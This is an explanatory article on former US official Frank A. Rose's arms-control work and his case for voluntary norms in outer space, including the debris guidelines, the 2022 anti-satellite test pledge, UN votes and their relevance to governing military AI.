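# Frank A. Rose on space security norms and military AI governance

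## Who Frank Rose is and what he has said about AI

Frank A. Rose is a former American official who has spent most of his career on arms control, the effort by rival states to limit their weapons or how they use them. At the State Department, his work included outer space, where he and his colleagues pursued voluntary rules of conduct while a treaty on space weapons could not be agreed. Governments now face a similar choice over military artificial intelligence (AI), which ranges from software that sorts surveillance images to autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated. They can wait for a treaty, or they can start with non-binding rules, published policies and regular contact between rivals, as the United States tried to do in space.

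Rose joined the State Department in June 2009, after posts at the Pentagon and on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee. As deputy assistant secretary for space and defense policy, he handled military space policy, missile defense, chemical and biological weapons and conventional arms, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Biography of Frank A. Rose*. He also led the US negotiation of the 2011 agreement to base missile defenses in Romania, so he has worked on binding agreements as well as voluntary ones. From 2014 to 2017 he was assistant secretary for arms control, verification and compliance. He then spent eight months at the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center for military space, before moving to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in March 2018, according to the dates in his Brookings résumé, *Frank A. Rose*. From 2021 to 2024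 he was second in command of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads. He is now president of Chevalier Strategic Advisors, a consultancy on geopolitics and defense technology, according to his Just Security contributor profile, *Frank A. Rose*.

In arms control, a norm of responsible behavior is a shared expectation of how states should act. Governments may write it down, but it does not bind them in law. For example, if several governments announce that they will not blow up satellites in weapons tests, their promise becomes a norm once other states come to expect the same of everyone. If the governments put that promise into a treaty and ratify it, the treaty is a legally binding instrument, and a state that breaks it violates international law. Governments can also take voluntary steps such as notifying others before a launch,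 inviting foreign officials to visit a site, or publishing their military space policy. Diplomats call these steps transparency and confidence-building measures (TCBMs). They are meant to make a state's intentions easier for others to read, and they need not limit any weapon.

Verification means checking, by agreed means such as inspections or by a state's own satellites and radars, that another state does what it has promised. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses the dilemma that access that lets a rival confirm compliance may also show it where to strike in a war. Attribution means establishing who carried out an act. An inspector counting missiles in a silo field already knows whose they are, but engineers examining a failed satellite may not know whether an enemy or a faulty battery disabled it. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses.

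### Space and cyberspace

In December 2016, near the end of his time as assistant secretary, Rose brought several of these ideas together in a speech at the University of Virginia, which he later adapted for *Emerging Threats* (Rose, 2017). He discussed US dependence on satellites, computer networks and undersea cables. The cables carried about 97 percent of transoceanic communications in 2015. He expected a determined enemy to attack all three together. He pointed out that the domains were already entangled, since a cyberattack in 2014 had compromised four US weather satellites.

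Rose said that space and cyberspace present similar obstacles to traditional arms control. The systems are dual-use, many actors have them, and attribution and verification are both hard. He did not explain these obstacles further, but the reasons are not hard to work out. Cold War nuclear treaties dealt with missiles, bombers and submarines, which were large, mostly single-purpose and owned by two governments. A satellite that can approach another to repair it can also approach to damage it, so banning the hardware would also end the repair service, and an inspector could not tell from the satellite how its owner meant to use it. A treaty between two governments would not bind any other government or company. A state that can conceal its responsibility for an attack can also break an agreement with little fear of consequences.

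He proposed seeking agreement that existing international law, including the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict, applies in both domains, then building on it with norms that would "referee behavior in these largely unregulated domains". He also called for better monitoring and verification to make attribution easier, closer work with allies, and a credible threat of response across domains.

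Norms offer a way around one obstacle Rose had listed, the dual-use problem, because governments can agree on what nobody should do with a satellite without agreeing on which satellites to ban. They don't solve the attribution problem, which he also listed. Rose complained that space and cyberspace lacked "widely accepted and enforceable norms of responsible behavior". Only other states can enforce a non-binding norm, by choosing to condemn the violator, impose sanctions or respond in kind, and to do any of these they need to know who broke the norm.

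### Political agreements in place of treaties

By 2025 Rose had extended his preference for voluntary arrangements from space to nuclear weapons. In Just Security's *The Future of Arms Control*, he called the existing arms control regime "effectively dead". Its last major piece was New START, which capped the deployed long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. The treaty did not cover China, and Rose cited projections that China would have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030 and perhaps 1,500 by 2035. He argued that any new framework had to include China.

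He also thought it would have to rest on political agreements, because gridlock in Washington made new treaties unlikely and technology was changing too quickly for them. Rose granted that such agreements are sometimes harder to enforce, but he considered them easier to carry out and revise. His precedents were the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on European security; the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which supplier states coordinate export controls; and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, up to the US withdrawal.

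The export-control groups are weak evidence about what a voluntary agreement between the United States and China could achieve, because China belongs to neither. The Iran deal is better evidence, but it both supports and weakens his case. International inspectors checked Iran's compliance closely, which shows that an agreement can have serious verification without being legally binding. But a new president withdrew from the deal without needing Congress's approval.

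Rose next recommended that negotiators put stability ahead of warhead reductions, which had been their recent focus, and concentrate on the risks of miscalculation, escalation and accidental use. He gave the example of limits on heavy land-based missiles that each carry several warheads. Such a missile can destroy several targets but is itself a single target, which gives both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis. Removing it can make a crisis safer even if the total number of warheads stays the same. The example fits poorly with his preference for political agreements, since Rose took it from START I and START II, which were both treaties. He did not explain why rivals would accept such a demanding limit on hardware in a political agreement.

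New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Commentators called this the first time in fifty years that the major nuclear powers had been without a strategic arms agreement. Rose replied in Just Security's *The End of Treaty Nostalgia* that this history was wrong. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 was a five-year stopgap. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979, but it never entered into force. Strategic forces first came under a binding and verifiable treaty in 1994, when START I took effect. In his view, the great successes of arms control came because the Cold War was ending, since treaties "follow geopolitics; they do not override it."

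Two details in that history support his case for political agreements, although he did not use them that way. Washington and Moscow largely kept to the SALT II limits until 1986, even though no treaty in force required it. New START was legally binding, but that was not enough to preserve transparency. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never properly resumed, and Russia halted the required data exchanges in 2023.

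Rose recommended risk reduction, transparency measures, crisis communication and "selective constraints". He did not expect China to discuss any of it soon. Every US administration since Bill Clinton's had tried and failed to draw China into talks. In both articles Rose concluded that the United States might have to "build up" its own forces before it could "build down". His model was the 1980s, when NATO answered new Soviet missiles in Europe with missiles of its own, and the United States and the Soviet Union then agreed to eliminate that class of weapon in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

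It is not clear that the history of the INF Treaty supports both of Rose's lessons. He credited the treaty to the political thaw, but he also credited NATO's deployments with getting Moscow to negotiate. Both may be true, since the missiles could have started serious bargaining and the thaw could have allowed the two sides to finish it. But if the thaw was the main cause, a US build-up aimed at China might lead to more missiles on both sides and no talks. Rose's maxim about geopolitics also raises a question about norms. In 2017 he hoped that rules of the road in space and cyberspace would help create the conditions for nuclear reductions, which makes norms a cause of better relations. By 2026 he was describing treaties as a result of better relations, and he did not say whether voluntary norms are a cause or a result.

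### Rose on AI

In a 2018 Brookings brief, Rose argued in detail for voluntary norms in outer space. He has also argued, more briefly, for political agreements on nuclear weapons. His published remarks on AI amount to a few sentences, and he does not propose space norms as a model for governing military AI in them, so that idea is an inference from his work.

The passage that comes closest to it is in the 2025 Just Security article, where Rose wrote that binding treaties that take decades to negotiate do not suit a world in which AI and cyber capabilities "can upend deterrence in real time". He was explaining why nuclear arms control needed a new form, not discussing rules for AI as such. But his reasoning would apply at least as well to an agreement on AI, because negotiators would be trying to regulate the same technology that was outpacing them.

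In the same article, Rose argued that AI, cyber capabilities and space systems are no substitute for nuclear weapons but shape the context in which leaders make nuclear decisions. He drew a comparison with anti-satellite weapons. During the Cold War, governments feared an attack on satellites less for the loss of the satellites than because it could keep them from detecting an incoming nuclear strike. Rose wanted future frameworks to consider how the newer technologies affect early-warning systems and the command of nuclear forces, but he did not think negotiators had to settle every question about how states might use them. This limited agenda would cover an AI system that supplies data to a missile-warning center but leave most uses of AI on a conventional battlefield to another forum.

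Rose has written in favor of building autonomous weapons. His *Nine steps to make Golden Dome a true success* (Rose, 2025) advised the Trump administration on its planned missile shield for the United States. He urged more prototypes of high-energy lasers, high-power microwaves and "autonomous AI interceptors", with the aim of fielding them by fiscal 2028. His reason was cost, since a defender who fires an expensive missile at each cheap drone will run out of money or missiles before the attacker runs out of drones.

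Rose was more careful about space in the same piece. He opposed deploying space-based interceptors without rigorous study of their feasibility, cost and geopolitical effects, and he asked the administration to lead international work on norms for outer space. He attached no such conditions to the autonomous interceptors and called for no norms on AI. One possible explanation is that a weapon that shoots down drones leaves no debris in orbit and does not threaten Russia's or China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rose did not give these reasons, and he may have omitted such conditions and norms only because he was writing about missile defense.

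A second sign of the same attitude is in *Beyond submarines*, an article Rose wrote for The Interpreter in September 2025. It is about AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose Pillar II covers advanced military technology. The photo caption is a recommendation that the partners prioritize the "development and deployment of sea- and air-based autonomous systems". None of this conflicts with support for norms, since Rose has long wanted both military strength and rules of conduct in space. But his specific recommendations on military AI so far have been to build more of it, which is relevant to anyone who cites him in favor of restraint.

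Rose did not mention AI in three other places where it might have come up: the 2017 remarks, the 2026 article on New START, and *President Trump should secure America's nuclear future* (Miller and Rose, 2026), which calls for making the NNSA independent of the Department of Energy. *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) paired American and Chinese experts on a series of subjects. Rose wrote the American view on space, and Lora Saalman wrote the American view on AI.

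Others have addressed the question directly. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* argues that limits on military AI depend on whether they are feasible and whether states want them, which depends partly on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its horror. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, is closer to Rose's own work. The center's researchers doubt that governments can rebuild the old treaty system with three leading nuclear powers instead of two. They see more promise at the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons, because worry about AI has already produced modest cooperation outside the traditional formats, and they have begun a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept.

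## The case for voluntary norms that Rose drew from space diplomacy

Rose made his fullest argument for voluntary norms in *Safeguarding the Heavens*, a policy brief from June 2018. At the time, some American analysts wanted to spread the work of US satellites across many smaller ones, which would be harder for an enemy to knock out. Others wanted the United States to build its own anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons to deter Russia and China. Rose (2018) saw merit in both ideas but thought the response also had to include diplomacy.

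Rose gave three reasons why norms matter. They define bad behavior, which makes it easier to call out. They can make crowded orbits safer. They can also reduce the risk that rivals misread each other's actions and start a conflict by accident.

China's ASAT test of January 11, 2007, is Rose's main example of the behavior that norms should discourage. A ground-launched missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite, Fengyun-1C. *Managing China's Rise in Outer Space* (Rose, 2020) gives the altitude as 865 kilometers, where the air is too thin to bring fragments down quickly. The test left more than 3,000 pieces larger than 10 centimeters, which may stay in orbit for hundreds of years and have passed close to China's own satellites hundreds of times. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Avoiding Space Collisions*, Rose said in a Prague speech that operators had moved satellites more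 than 100 times since the start of 2010 to avoid this debris. A norm against such tests would therefore protect China's satellites along with everyone else's.

The reaction to the test fits less well with Rose's first reason. Robin Dickey recounted in a 2021 paper for the Aerospace Corporation that Japan, India, Russia and several other countries condemned the test. The UN General Assembly did not endorse guidelines on debris until the December after the test, so governments criticized the behavior before the UN had defined it as bad. A written norm still makes criticism harder to dismiss, because the accused government has usually accepted the standard beforehand.

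Rose did not explain how norms prevent miscalculation, but the mechanism is fairly simple. Suppose a missile-warning satellite fails during a crisis, soon after a rival's satellite came near it. If states normally announce close approaches and the rival gave no notice, the owner has good reason to suspect an attack. If the rival announced and explained the approach days earlier, the owner has more reason to look for a technical fault first.

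### Agreements that won consensus

Rose considered the UN Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines of 2007 one of the most successful efforts of this kind. Under the guidelines, operators should release less debris in normal operations, lower the chance of accidental collisions and avoid destroying satellites on purpose. The guidelines are not legally binding, but Rose reported that several countries had written them into domestic laws and regulations. Satellite companies need a license from their government, which can make debris rules a condition. In 2018, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission approved a large SpaceX constellation but required the company to submit an updated debris plan.

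Rose did not name the countries that had adopted the guidelines into law, and the United States was following its own rules before the guidelines existed. NASA and the Defense Department drew up debris practices in the late 1990s, and the National Security Council adopted them in 2000. NASA then took them to a committee of national space agencies, whose recommendations became the basis for the UN text.

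Compliance has been uneven. Operators are supposed to remove satellites from low orbit after their missions end. Dickey's Aerospace Corporation paper reported that the share of satellites left there for more than 25 years fell from about 60 percent to just over 20 percent between 2000 and 2018. But measured by mass, the share stayed at around 40 percent, which suggests most of the improvement came from lighter satellites. Some operators saw too little benefit in paying for voluntary compliance.

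The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) began work on a broader set of guidelines in 2010. These Long-Term Sustainability Guidelines cover debris and safe operations, space weather, national regulation and the use of space for development on Earth. Under one provision in a draft from COPUOS (2017), states should apply the 2007 debris guidelines when they write their own regulations, so one voluntary agreement reinforces another. All 84 members of the committee accepted the first 12 guidelines in 2016, and a subcommittee agreed on nine more in February 2018. SpaceNews reported that final approval of all 21 was delayed until June 2019 because Russia wanted seven additions.

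Rose had a direct part in the third success. In 2012 and 2013 he was the American member of a UN group of experts from 15 countries, including China and Russia. Victor Vasiliev, a Russian diplomat, chaired it. The group's consensus report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures in Outer Space* (2013), recommended that states voluntarily:

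- publish their space policies and strategies, including those on security, and report their military spending on space
- share data on the orbits of space objects and warn operators of possible collisions
- announce launches in advance, and warn others of risky maneuvers, dangerous re-entries and satellites that are out of control
- avoid deliberate destruction that creates long-lived debris or, if they consider it necessary, tell other affected states and carry it out at a low altitude
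- allow visits to launch sites and control centers, and demonstrate rockets and other space technology
- consult one another regularly, including through military channels, to clear up ambiguous situations

The experts also set three criteria for any new transparency and confidence-building measure: somebody should already have shown that it works, other states should be able to confirm that a government is carrying it out, and it should reduce a cause of mistrust. Launch notifications are a good fit because other governments can compare them with what their own sensors detect. A published military strategy is harder to confirm, since a government can leave out whatever it wants to hide.

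The United States, Russia and China then co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution urging all states to carry out the recommendations. Rose wrote that it was the first resolution on space security the three had co-sponsored. But the recommendations were easy to accept because states were to follow them only "to the greatest extent practicable" and in line with their national interests. Dickey described the follow-through as lackluster. The experts saw voluntary measures as a possible basis for later binding obligations, but said such measures could not replace the verification of arms control agreements. Rose's brief put less emphasis on binding obligations, though he noted that non-binding UN resolutions had prepared the way for the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

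### Why the European code failed

The European Union's proposed International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities was also voluntary. Introduced in 2008, it would have committed states not to damage or destroy space objects, with exceptions for protecting human life, reducing debris and self-defense. The EU invited governments to New York in July 2015 to negotiate the final text, and 109 sent delegations, but they changed the program at the start of the week and never negotiated. According to the chair's summary, *Multilateral Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (Marchisio, 2015), many participants would negotiate only under a UN mandate and by consensus.

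Rose blamed the EU's diplomacy, saying the EU had failed to win over the major space powers early on, especially Russia and China, and had no good plan for building wider support. Officials from non-EU countries often told him that the EU had never consulted them. Russian colleagues complained that the Europeans had "stolen the idea" from an earlier Russian-sponsored UN resolution. Rose thought that Russia might have accepted the code as a step toward a treaty, and that China would then probably have followed.

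There is some evidence for this. In the 2013 expert report, Russia and China endorsed the idea of a code but did not support the EU's draft, according to the Stimson Center's *GGE Report on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures in Outer Space Activities*. But a 2015 commentary in SpaceNews credited the EU with adopting most of the suggestions from three rounds of consultation in 2013 and 2014. If a lack of consultation was the main problem, the EU had tried to fix it before the New York meeting, and the code still failed.

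Others put more weight on disagreements over substance. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst who supported the code, agreed in Arms Control Wonk's *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (2015) that the drafting had not been inclusive enough, but he thought Russia and China mainly wanted delay. The two countries argued that the code should cover only peaceful uses of space and that its reference to self-defense could open the way to weapons there. Mallory Stewart, a State Department official, blamed disagreement over basic terms such as "space weapon", according to Arms Control Today's *Space Code Process Called 'Unsuccessful'* (2016).

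If the EU simply handled the process badly, a better-run effort could succeed with much the same text. But if governments could not agree on what counts as a weapon or when they may use force, making the text voluntary did not remove the hardest part of the negotiation. Rose himself criticized the Russian–Chinese draft treaty on space weapons partly because it did not adequately define a weapon in space.

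### A collision warning to China

The direct link between American and Chinese satellite-tracking centers is a more modest achievement, but it shows most clearly how a voluntary measure can work. It depends on space situational awareness (SSA), the tracking of objects in orbit and the prediction of collisions. In 2010 Bird, then at US Strategic Command, described the American procedure in *Sharing Space Situational Awareness Data*.

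Imagine a Chinese satellite in low orbit on course to pass very close to a piece of debris. Before the change, a warning would have gone through these steps:

1. The Joint Space Operations Center in California predicted the paths of all active satellites and compared them with those of the other objects it tracked.
2. It prepared a warning if the satellite would come within 1 kilometer of the debris in the next 72 hours, and within 200 meters measured vertically.
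3. The center sent the warning to the Pentagon, which passed it to the State Department, which passed it to the US embassy in Beijing. The embassy gave it to a contact at the Chinese foreign ministry. Rose described this chain to the Financial Times, as quoted in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Now Has a Space Hotline With China*.
4. The ministry had to get the warning to the organization that controlled the satellite.
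5. The satellite's controllers decided whether to move it, planned a maneuver and checked that the new path was safe.

Bird complained that going through embassies used up part of the 72 hours. He gave no typical delay, but if each of the five handovers between the tracking center and the satellite's controllers took ten hours, the controllers would have had 22 hours left. This was more than an occasional problem, since the United States sent China 147 warnings in one year, according to Rose's Prague speech, *Defining Space Security for the 21st Century*.

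As late as 2013, the United States had to send one such warning to a fax number in China, Craig Kafura wrote in War on the Rocks' *Renew Space Dialogue with China* (2022). In July 2014 the Chinese foreign ministry promised to supply email addresses for the organizations responsible for spacecraft. China then asked for warnings to go straight to its satellite operators. General John Hyten, head of Air Force Space Command, called the request "a big deal", SpaceNews reported that December. By 2015 the California center had a direct link to the Beijing Institute for Telecommunications and Tracking. This combined steps 3 and 4 into a single message, so the Chinese controllers could have most of the 72 hours.

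Neither side had to give up a weapon or allow an inspection. China received better warnings, and the United States reduced the chance of a collision whose debris could hit American satellites. It is unclear how many collisions the link prevented, if any. Breaking Defense's *China Reaches Out To US For Space Data* reported that China had never acknowledged the earlier warnings. Years later, a senior American commander said that his emails still got no reply, according to Payload's *US Urges Open Comms With Beijing in Orbit*. The link carried routine safety messages, although some newspapers called it a hotline. Dean Cheng, a specialist on the Chinese military, predicted in the Breaking Defense article that Chinese officials would not use it to talk during a crisis.

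### The six lessons

Rose's first lesson was to prefer non-binding agreements. He argued that treaties were too slow for the pace of change, a point he later made about nuclear weapons. Voluntary norms had also survived changes of administration in Washington. The George W. Bush administration opposed new legal limits on American activity in space but strongly supported the debris guidelines. The Obama administration pursued voluntary measures more actively, and officials in the first Trump administration also endorsed them. This record is good evidence that a government can accept a norm when it would reject a treaty.

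Rose's cases do not show that the successful agreements succeeded because they lacked legal force. The table includes the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which he cited to support a different lesson, and a Russian-backed resolution against being the first to place weapons in space.

| Initiative | Legally binding? | Major space powers agreed? | Result by mid-2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Yes | In force |
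| UN debris guidelines, 2007 | No | Yes | Endorsed by the General Assembly |
| UN expert report, 2013 | No | Yes | Endorsed by the General Assembly |
| UN sustainability guidelines, from 2010 | No | Yes | First 12 endorsed, nine more near approval |
| EU code of conduct, 2008 | No | No | Stalled |
| No First Placement resolution, 2014 | No | No | Passed with 121 votes, but not by consensus |
| Russian–Chinese draft treaty, 2008 | Yes | No | Stalled |

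Three of the five voluntary efforts succeeded, as did one of the two binding ones. Seven cases are too few to support a general rule, especially when the person who chose them took part in several. The voluntary agreements were not always quick. The first sustainability guidelines took six years, while negotiators finished the test ban in 12 days after years of stalemate. In an Aerospace Corporation paper, Dickey attributed that speed to unusual conditions, since the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened the public, few countries had the relevant technology, and a nuclear explosion in space was hard to hide. Rose's lesson is more convincing as a judgment about recent decades, when governments have concluded few treaties on space, than as a claim about norms in general.

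Rose's second lesson was to consult allies. The Obama administration had set up more than 20 bilateral dialogues on space security, with allies such as France and Japan and newer partners such as India and Brazil. Rose wanted the Trump administration to revive this work, which had largely gone dormant at the State Department. He did not identify any norm that the dialogues had produced. His best evidence for consultation is the resentment the EU caused by neglecting to consult other countries.

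Third, Rose advised the United States to keep talking to Russia and China, both to find areas of cooperation and to deliver deterrent warnings. He credited talks with Russia with laying the groundwork for the 2013 expert report, and the US–China Space Security Talks with helping to reduce the risk of collisions. But the US–China talks began in May 2016, after the direct link was in place, and lapsed after two rounds that year. The link grew out of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a broader annual meeting between the two governments. That still supports his advice, since the two sides needed some regular meeting at which to raise the problem.

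Rose's fourth lesson was that multilateral norms need the agreement of all the major space powers. This fits every row of the table, but it is partly true by definition, because COPUOS and the expert group worked by consensus and Russia, China or the United States could have blocked any of their agreements. Rose also counted the No First Placement resolution as a failure because more than 50 countries opposed it or abstained, even though 121 voted for it. The advice is still sound, because a norm against destroying satellites does little good if the few states able to destroy them reject it. In the brief's executive summary, Rose listed a different fourth recommendation, to reduce the risk of miscalculation among the major space powers.

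Rose's fifth lesson was to tie security to a practical hazard that everyone shares. Such hazards may explain more about how space rules came about than his preference for non-binding rules does. In 1962 an American nuclear test in space, Starfish Prime, damaged or destroyed about a third of the satellites then in orbit. A year later the United States and the Soviet Union banned such tests by treaty. Debris also threatens satellites indiscriminately, and it led to voluntary guidelines. In both cases, each side could protect its own satellites by restraining itself if others did the same. The European code also aimed to limit debris, but the shared hazard was not enough to save it when it raised disputes about weapons and self-defense.

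Finally, Rose wanted governments to consult companies. He cited an estimate that commercial activity made up 76 percent of the global space economy in 2016, and he praised COPUOS for including industry in its discussions. None of his cases shows that companies helped bring about an agreement, and the 2013 expert group succeeded without any company representatives. The stronger reason to include companies is that they operate many of the satellites and have to carry out the rules. In a later agreement with NASA, for instance, SpaceX promised to move its Starlink satellites whenever they might collide with NASA's spacecraft.

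## Whether voluntary norms have restrained states in space

Russia and China have long argued that voluntary norms deal with the wrong problem, because a state can promise to behave responsibly in space and still keep weapons there. Since 2008 they have therefore sought a legally binding ban on the weapons themselves. According to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使呼吁防止外空军备竞赛和武器化* (2026), China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told the UN in October 2026 that voluntary rules had proved unable to stop states from putting weapons in space, and that every other rule for space would suffer until governments dealt with this. The United States had admitted a month earlier that it had weapons in orbit, which gave him a recent example.

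### A ban on weapons or rules for behavior

Russia and China submitted their draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Its main obligations would bar states from placing weapons of any kind in space and from using or threatening force against objects there. Russia also promotes a political promise not to be the first to place weapons in space, which 37 countries had joined by October 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026). Russia treats such voluntary commitments as a step toward the treaty, and the annual UN resolution on "no first placement" urges governments to start work on the draft.

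Cuba and Pakistan shared the concern about norms in the debate recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). Cuba said that the focus on voluntary behavior made a treaty less of a priority. Pakistan objected that norms did not address weapons built specifically for war in space. It also warned that without verifiable criteria, governments could misuse the word "irresponsible" for political ends. But it accepted that voluntary measures had helped produce binding ones in the past.

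Rose opposed the draft treaty for three reasons that American officials had given for years: it had no effective verification, did not cover ground-based ASAT weapons, and had no workable definition of a space weapon. The second objection is especially serious because every satellite destroyed in a test since 2007 was hit by a missile launched from the Earth's surface. Under the draft, a state could keep such missiles and test them on its own satellites, as long as it did not use or threaten force against another country's satellites.

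Li replied that the draft is the only proposal for a binding agreement on space weapons and that China welcomes suggestions for improving it. This is a fair answer to the second objection, since negotiators could add a clause on ground-based missiles. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* points out that the United States also weakened its position by opposing the draft for years without offering an alternative. But a willingness to negotiate does not solve the problems of definition and verification, since so many satellites are dual-use.

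New Zealand raised a different problem with the "no first placement" promise. The promise applies only to the first state to put a weapon in space, so it may imply that other states are then free to do the same. Mexico supports the resolution but has formally stated that it does not accept that states would have a right to follow.

### Tests and votes since 2018

India destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in March 2019. It chose a target at an altitude of roughly 300 kilometers, where air drag brings most fragments down within months. The 2013 UN expert group's advice on altitude may have influenced this choice, although India also had its own satellites to protect.

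Russia's November 2021 test is harder to reconcile with a working norm. Russia had accepted the 2007 debris guidelines and the 2013 report, but it destroyed an old satellite at a higher altitude and created more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris. The International Space Station, which had Russian cosmonauts aboard, had to maneuver to avoid some of them in June 2022, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025). The 16 destructive tests since 1968 created more than 6,300 pieces of debris, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022), and most of them came from Russia's test and China's 2007 test.

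The United States responded on April 18, 2022, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced that it would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent ASAT missiles, which fly from the Earth to their target without first entering orbit. The pledge avoids two of the objections to the draft treaty. It restricts an act, so nobody has to define a space weapon, and other countries' radars can detect a violation from the missile's launch or the debris.

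The pledge is also narrow. Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the wording would still allow tests against simulated targets. The pledge does not stop the United States from developing these missiles or firing them in a war, and the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that it does not cover weapons launched from orbit. It required little change from the United States, which had last destroyed a satellite in 2008. The Secure World Foundation said the announcement confirmed an implicit policy in place since then (SatNews, *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing*, 2022).

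By January 2025, 37 other states had made the same commitment, including Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea and all 27 members of the European Union. None of them had ever destroyed a satellite. Russia, China and India, the only countries besides the United States that had, did not join. In December 2022, when the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the pledge, Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. *The Next Space Security Norm* (Dickey, 2024) recounted that critics in Moscow, Beijing and Tehran described the pledge as insignificant, or as a cynical attempt to deny others a capability the United States already had.

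The resolution passed with 155 votes, but at least 117 of the countries that voted for it had not made the pledge themselves two years later. Most have no anti-satellite missiles and would give up nothing by joining. Their votes show that they disapprove of the tests, but not that they would act against a country that carried one out.

| UN text | Date | For | Against | Abstained | Russia | China | United States |
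|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group on norms (committee vote) | 2021 | 163 | 8 | 9 | Against | Against | For |
| No destructive direct-ascent tests | December 2022 | 155 | 9 | 9 | Against | Against | For |
| No nuclear weapons in orbit (Security Council) | April 2024 | 13 | 1 | 1 | Veto | Abstained | For |
| No first placement of weapons | December 2025 | 123 | 52 | 5 | For | For | Against |
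| Transparency and confidence-building measures | December 2025 | 173 | 3 | 1 | For | For | Against |

The working group on norms met for four weeks in 2022 and 2023 and ended without an agreed report. Russia had objected from the start that the UN should concentrate on preventing an arms race, according to Payload's *UN Committee Votes “Yes” on Space Norms Resolution*. In the meetings, Russia and China wanted to discuss only binding limits on weapons, and Iran called the idea of "responsible behavior" discriminatory. Russia also tried to block discussion of how the law of armed conflict applies in space. The states therefore had trouble reaching even the agreement on existing law that Rose had wanted as a first step.

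States agreed more on some specific acts. Dickey read nearly 200 documents from the group's archive and found at least 33 states, including Russia, that linked physical contact with another state's satellite, or a related activity such as removing debris, to the owner's consent. Physical contact is easier to define than a dangerous approach, because orbital motion makes it very hard to agree on a minimum safe distance.

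The 2024 veto concerned an obligation that was already binding. American officials had accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the treaty. Russia, which wanted the text to cover weapons of every kind, vetoed it. The accusation remains unproven, but if it is correct, Russia was preparing to break a treaty while telling other governments that only treaties could keep weapons out of space. The episode is a reminder that binding rules also depend on whether the major powers want to keep them.

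### Weapons in orbit in 2026

The General Assembly has since set up another working group, intended to bring supporters of norms and supporters of a treaty into the same talks. It meets for two weeks a year from 2025 to 2028, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. At the first session, in April 2025, states fell back into their old disagreements, according to Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only*, and West saw only cautious progress in the second. At the third session, in July 2026, the Secure World Foundation suggested in its *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) that states promise not to intentionally create large amounts of debris by any means. That would extend the 2022 pledge to weapons fired from orbit.

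The American position has moved away from the one Rose represented. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the United States and two other countries voted in December 2025 against a resolution calling on states to support the 2013 expert group's recommendations, which Washington had once endorsed. The United States said it voted no because the new text mentioned the Russian–Chinese draft treaty.

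On September 14, 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", the first time it had acknowledged deploying weapons in space. He did not say what the weapons were. O'Meara's *The U.S. Has Weapons in Space. Now What?* (2026) reports that outside experts thought they were probably radio jammers but could not rule out something more destructive. The 2022 pledge appears to still be in force. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) cites it without reporting a withdrawal, and deploying a weapon in orbit does not violate it.

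China went further in late October, when it fired a weapon from a satellite. Reuters reported that the target was a missile launched from Earth and that it was unclear whether the test had worked. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said that China had tried to hide the test by launching a surface-to-air missile at the same time (AsiaOne, *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says*, 2026). China's foreign ministry did not respond to requests for comment. On October 30 the ministry had welcomed another committee vote for the "no first placement" resolution, which China co-sponsors (Cao, *外交部：愿推动外空探索成果惠及全人类*, 2026).

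These events give each side evidence against the other. Li was right that voluntary norms had not kept weapons out of orbit, although the 2022 pledge was never meant to do that. But China tested a space-based weapon while campaigning for a ban on such weapons. The American announcement also makes New Zealand's objection more pressing, because a government that has promised only not to be first can now say that the United States was first.

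*New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) reports Meink's explanation of why the United States changed course. He said that it and its allies had restricted their development of space weapons in the hope that others would do the same, but China had kept testing, and it had become "irresponsible" not to respond. If his account is accurate, American restraint did not persuade China to hold back. Meink had a reason to describe the history this way, because he was also seeking money for a missile shield that would include interceptors in space.

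### Why destructive missile tests have stopped

No country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a ground-launched missile since Russia did so in November 2021. Supporters of the pledge can argue that it has made such tests more politically damaging. A government that carried one out today would be going against a request from 155 countries, and it could not hide its responsibility.

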